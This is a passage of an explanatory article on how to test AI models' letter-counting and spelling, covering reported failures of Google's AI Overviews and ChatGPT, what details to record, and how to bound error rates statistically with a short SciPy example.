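In seven of these eight cases, the letter doesn't occur in the word. "How many Ps are in Google?" implies that there are some, which may make a model more likely to answer with a positive number. The strawberry question can't expose this weakness, so a test needs questions whose correct answer is zero.

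Some overviews also spelled the word out after giving a count. For "enigmatic", the spelling was correct and contradicted the count. For the l's in "Google", the overview changed the spelling to "Goolle", which matched its wrong count. Shrivastava describes a correct count of one p in "Trump" alongside the spelling "Trpum", an error that a tester who scored only the number would miss.

These examples don't give an error rate, because people post the failures that amuse them and rarely post correct answers. Shopifreaks mentions a user who found short words misspelled about two-thirds of the time, but doesn't say how many words the user tried.

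Google told TechCrunch that counting within words was a known challenge for language models and that it was working on a fix. In another reply, reported by Shopifreaks, a spokesperson said the errors were unrelated to the expanded AI search features Google had introduced about a week earlier.

Researchers were less hopeful about a complete fix. According to Exame's *Por que a IA do Google não consegue soletrar 'Google'* (2026), Sheridan Feucht, a doctoral student at Northeastern University, thinks it is hard even to define what a "word" should be for a model. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told TechCrunch that a model has an encoding of "the" but doesn't know about its letters. Guzdial's claim is too strong in general, since even small models can spell nearly all common words.

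### When a wrong answer disappears

The reporter at PC Gamer reproduced the overview's claim that "Google" contains two p's in Chrome. The overview later disappeared in Chrome but remained in Firefox. He suggested that Google might be turning off overviews for certain searches while it worked on a solution. That would remove the wrong answer without making the model better at counting.

A missing overview is weak evidence even of that, because many searches don't produce one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions in March and April 2026. A tester should therefore record "no answer" separately from a correct answer.

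Random strings can cause a similar problem in a search box. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that an overview may reply that the entry looks like a typo or "random keyboard input". The tester can't learn from such a reply whether the model can count the letters.

In September, Google also added a character counter to the overviews for people who search for such a tool (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Character Counter Tool*). The counter is an interactive widget for text the user supplies, so adding it doesn't show that the overviews now answer questions about letters correctly.

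### Recording what was tested

A claim about "ChatGPT" or "Google" is about a product, and the company can change the model behind it. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Someone who tested ChatGPT in May and again in August may have tested two different models. During a rollout, two people could get different models on the same day.

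Testing through an API, an interface that lets a program send questions to a chosen model, avoids some of this uncertainty. The tester should keep these details with the results:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model name and version | A product's name may cover several models |
| Date, and whether the test used an app, voice, search or an API | The same company may use different models in each |
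| Thinking setting, and number of reasoning tokens if available | A setting can be on without the model reasoning |
| Available tools, and a log of their use | A program may have done the counting |
| Hidden or personal instructions, and saved memory | They may contain an answer or change how the model replies |
| Full prompt and full reply | A space or quotation mark can change the tokens, and a reply can contain written steps |

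An API test leaves out the app's instructions, so it may give different results from the app. If the company's claim is about the app, the tester has to test the app too.

### Choosing settings and questions

The tester should put the same questions to the model in three settings:

1. Thinking and tools off, with an instruction to give only the answer.
2. Thinking on and tools off.
3. Thinking and tools on, as in ordinary use.

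The first setting tests direct answers. If the model writes out the letters anyway, the tester should score that reply separately, because it doesn't show what the model can do without written steps. Thinking can't be turned off in some models, so claims about their direct answers remain untested.

A program should pick the words at random from a large list and compute the correct answers. The tester should then remove "strawberry", the other berries and any word that a news story has used as an example of such errors. Random strings make a useful second group because the model can't have memorized their letter counts. The tester should report their scores separately, since random strings are often easier than words.

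The test needs spelling and editing tasks as well as counting questions with balanced answers, because a company could train a model to count letters without improving its editing. The tester should decide before the first run how to score replies with no answer, extra punctuation or the wrong format.

If the list of test words goes online, later models may train on it. Keeping half the words private allows a fair test of the next version.

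### No errors in 20 trials and in 300

Suppose that a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly. It may still have a substantial error rate, because an unreliable model can be right 20 times in a row by luck. If it gets each question wrong with probability p, independently, its chance of making no errors in n questions is

(1 − p)^n

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 20 | Chance of no errors in 300 |
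|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 12% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 36% | About 2 in 10 million |
| 1% | 82% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% |

A common standard is to rule out any error rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. To find the limit, the tester sets the formula equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 questions, the limit is 13.9%, so a result with no errors rules out a model that fails one question in five, but not one that fails one in ten. For 300 questions, the limit is 0.99%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, which gives 15% and 1%.

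Even 300 correct answers don't rule out an error rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a service that answered a million such questions would give about 5,000 wrong answers.

The limit also applies to each group of questions separately. If the 300 questions cover five operations equally, each operation has only 60. A perfect score on 60 insertions rules out error rates above 4.9%, so supporting a claim that the model's error rate on insertions is below 1% takes about 300 insertion questions.

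When there are some errors, the tester should report an interval around the error rate. One error in 20 and 15 errors in 300 are both 5%, but the second result is much more precise. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, runs from 0.9% to 23.6% for the first and from 3.1% to 8.1% for the second. Python's SciPy library can calculate it:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

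result = binomtest(15, 300)   # errors, questions
print(result.proportion_ci(method="wilson"))   # about 0.031 to 0.081
```

For zero errors in 300, this code gives an upper limit of 1.3% instead of 0.99%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more conservative. Either limit is acceptable if the tester says which one they used.

### Why repeats don't replace new words

Asking each question several times helps to separate chance errors from lasting ones, such as those caused by a wrongly learned spelling.

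But 20 words asked 15 times each are not equivalent to 300 different words. Suppose the model always fails on 5% of words and never fails on the rest. The chance that none of those difficult words is among the 20 is

0.95^20 = 0.36

In that case, the model will answer all 300 questions correctly, however often the tester repeats them. With 300 different words, the chance that none of them is difficult is about 2 in 10 million.

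A sensible plan is to test each of 300 words three times and count a word as failed if any of the three answers is wrong. The interval then estimates the share of words that fail at least once in three attempts, and n is 300 instead of 900. It applies only to words like those in the original list, so a test with no failures on common English words is weak evidence about surnames or Thai words.

The repeats should also fall on different days, because a company can change a product without changing its name.

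With five operations, 300 words, and three attempts in each of three settings, this plan requires 5 × 300 × 3 × 3 = 13,500 replies. A tester can save money by starting with 20 words in one setting and running the full test only if the model passes. If the true error rate is 10%, the small test has an 88% chance of finding at least one error, which is enough to reject a claim that the model never makes such errors.

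### Deciding whether anything was fixed

"Fixed" also implies that an earlier version failed, so the tester should run that version on the same questions if it is still available. If the earlier version also made no errors on 300 words, the test shows no improvement, though the new model might still have improved on harder words.

The next table gives invented results for counting, with 300 words in every setting:

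| Errors with thinking and tools off | With thinking only | With thinking and tools | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Direct errors are rare on such words |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | Written reasoning works around the failure |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | Reasoning helps, and tools remove the remaining errors |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | Tools don't help, perhaps because the model doesn't use them |

The result in the first row doesn't show that the model can handle letter tasks other than counting. If it also inserts letters incorrectly in 120 of 300 words, it may have been trained specifically on counting. In the third row, the tester should check the tool log before attributing the result to code, because an update that adds tools may also change other parts of the product.

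All but the last of these models would count reliably in ordinary use, and a company could truthfully say that its product had improved. The first column shows whether the company could also say that the model itself can count letters in a direct answer.

### Evidence on the frontier models of 2026

The public failures of 2026 are poor evidence about the most capable models. TechRadar names GPT-5.5 but reports one reply per word and doesn't give the thinking setting. Landymore reports that the ChatGPT Voice miscount came from an older model. For AI Overviews, the coverage doesn't identify the model that wrote the faulty answers. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes bringing Gemini 3.5 Flash's coding abilities into Search, but that doesn't show that Flash counted the p's. Even if it had, a fast model's score wouldn't show what a larger model can do.

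Larger tests don't fill this gap either. SyntaxBench covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and SubTokenTest has no scores for models newer than GPT-5. Neither test provides an error rate for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no basis for assuming that these models are as weak as the open ones or that they make no errors.

Other researchers may have tested the newest models on letter-level tasks. A useful result would include the exact model version, separate scores for answers given directly and answers given after thinking, and whether the model could run code. A single score for "ChatGPT" would leave out the most important information, which is how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the product built around it.
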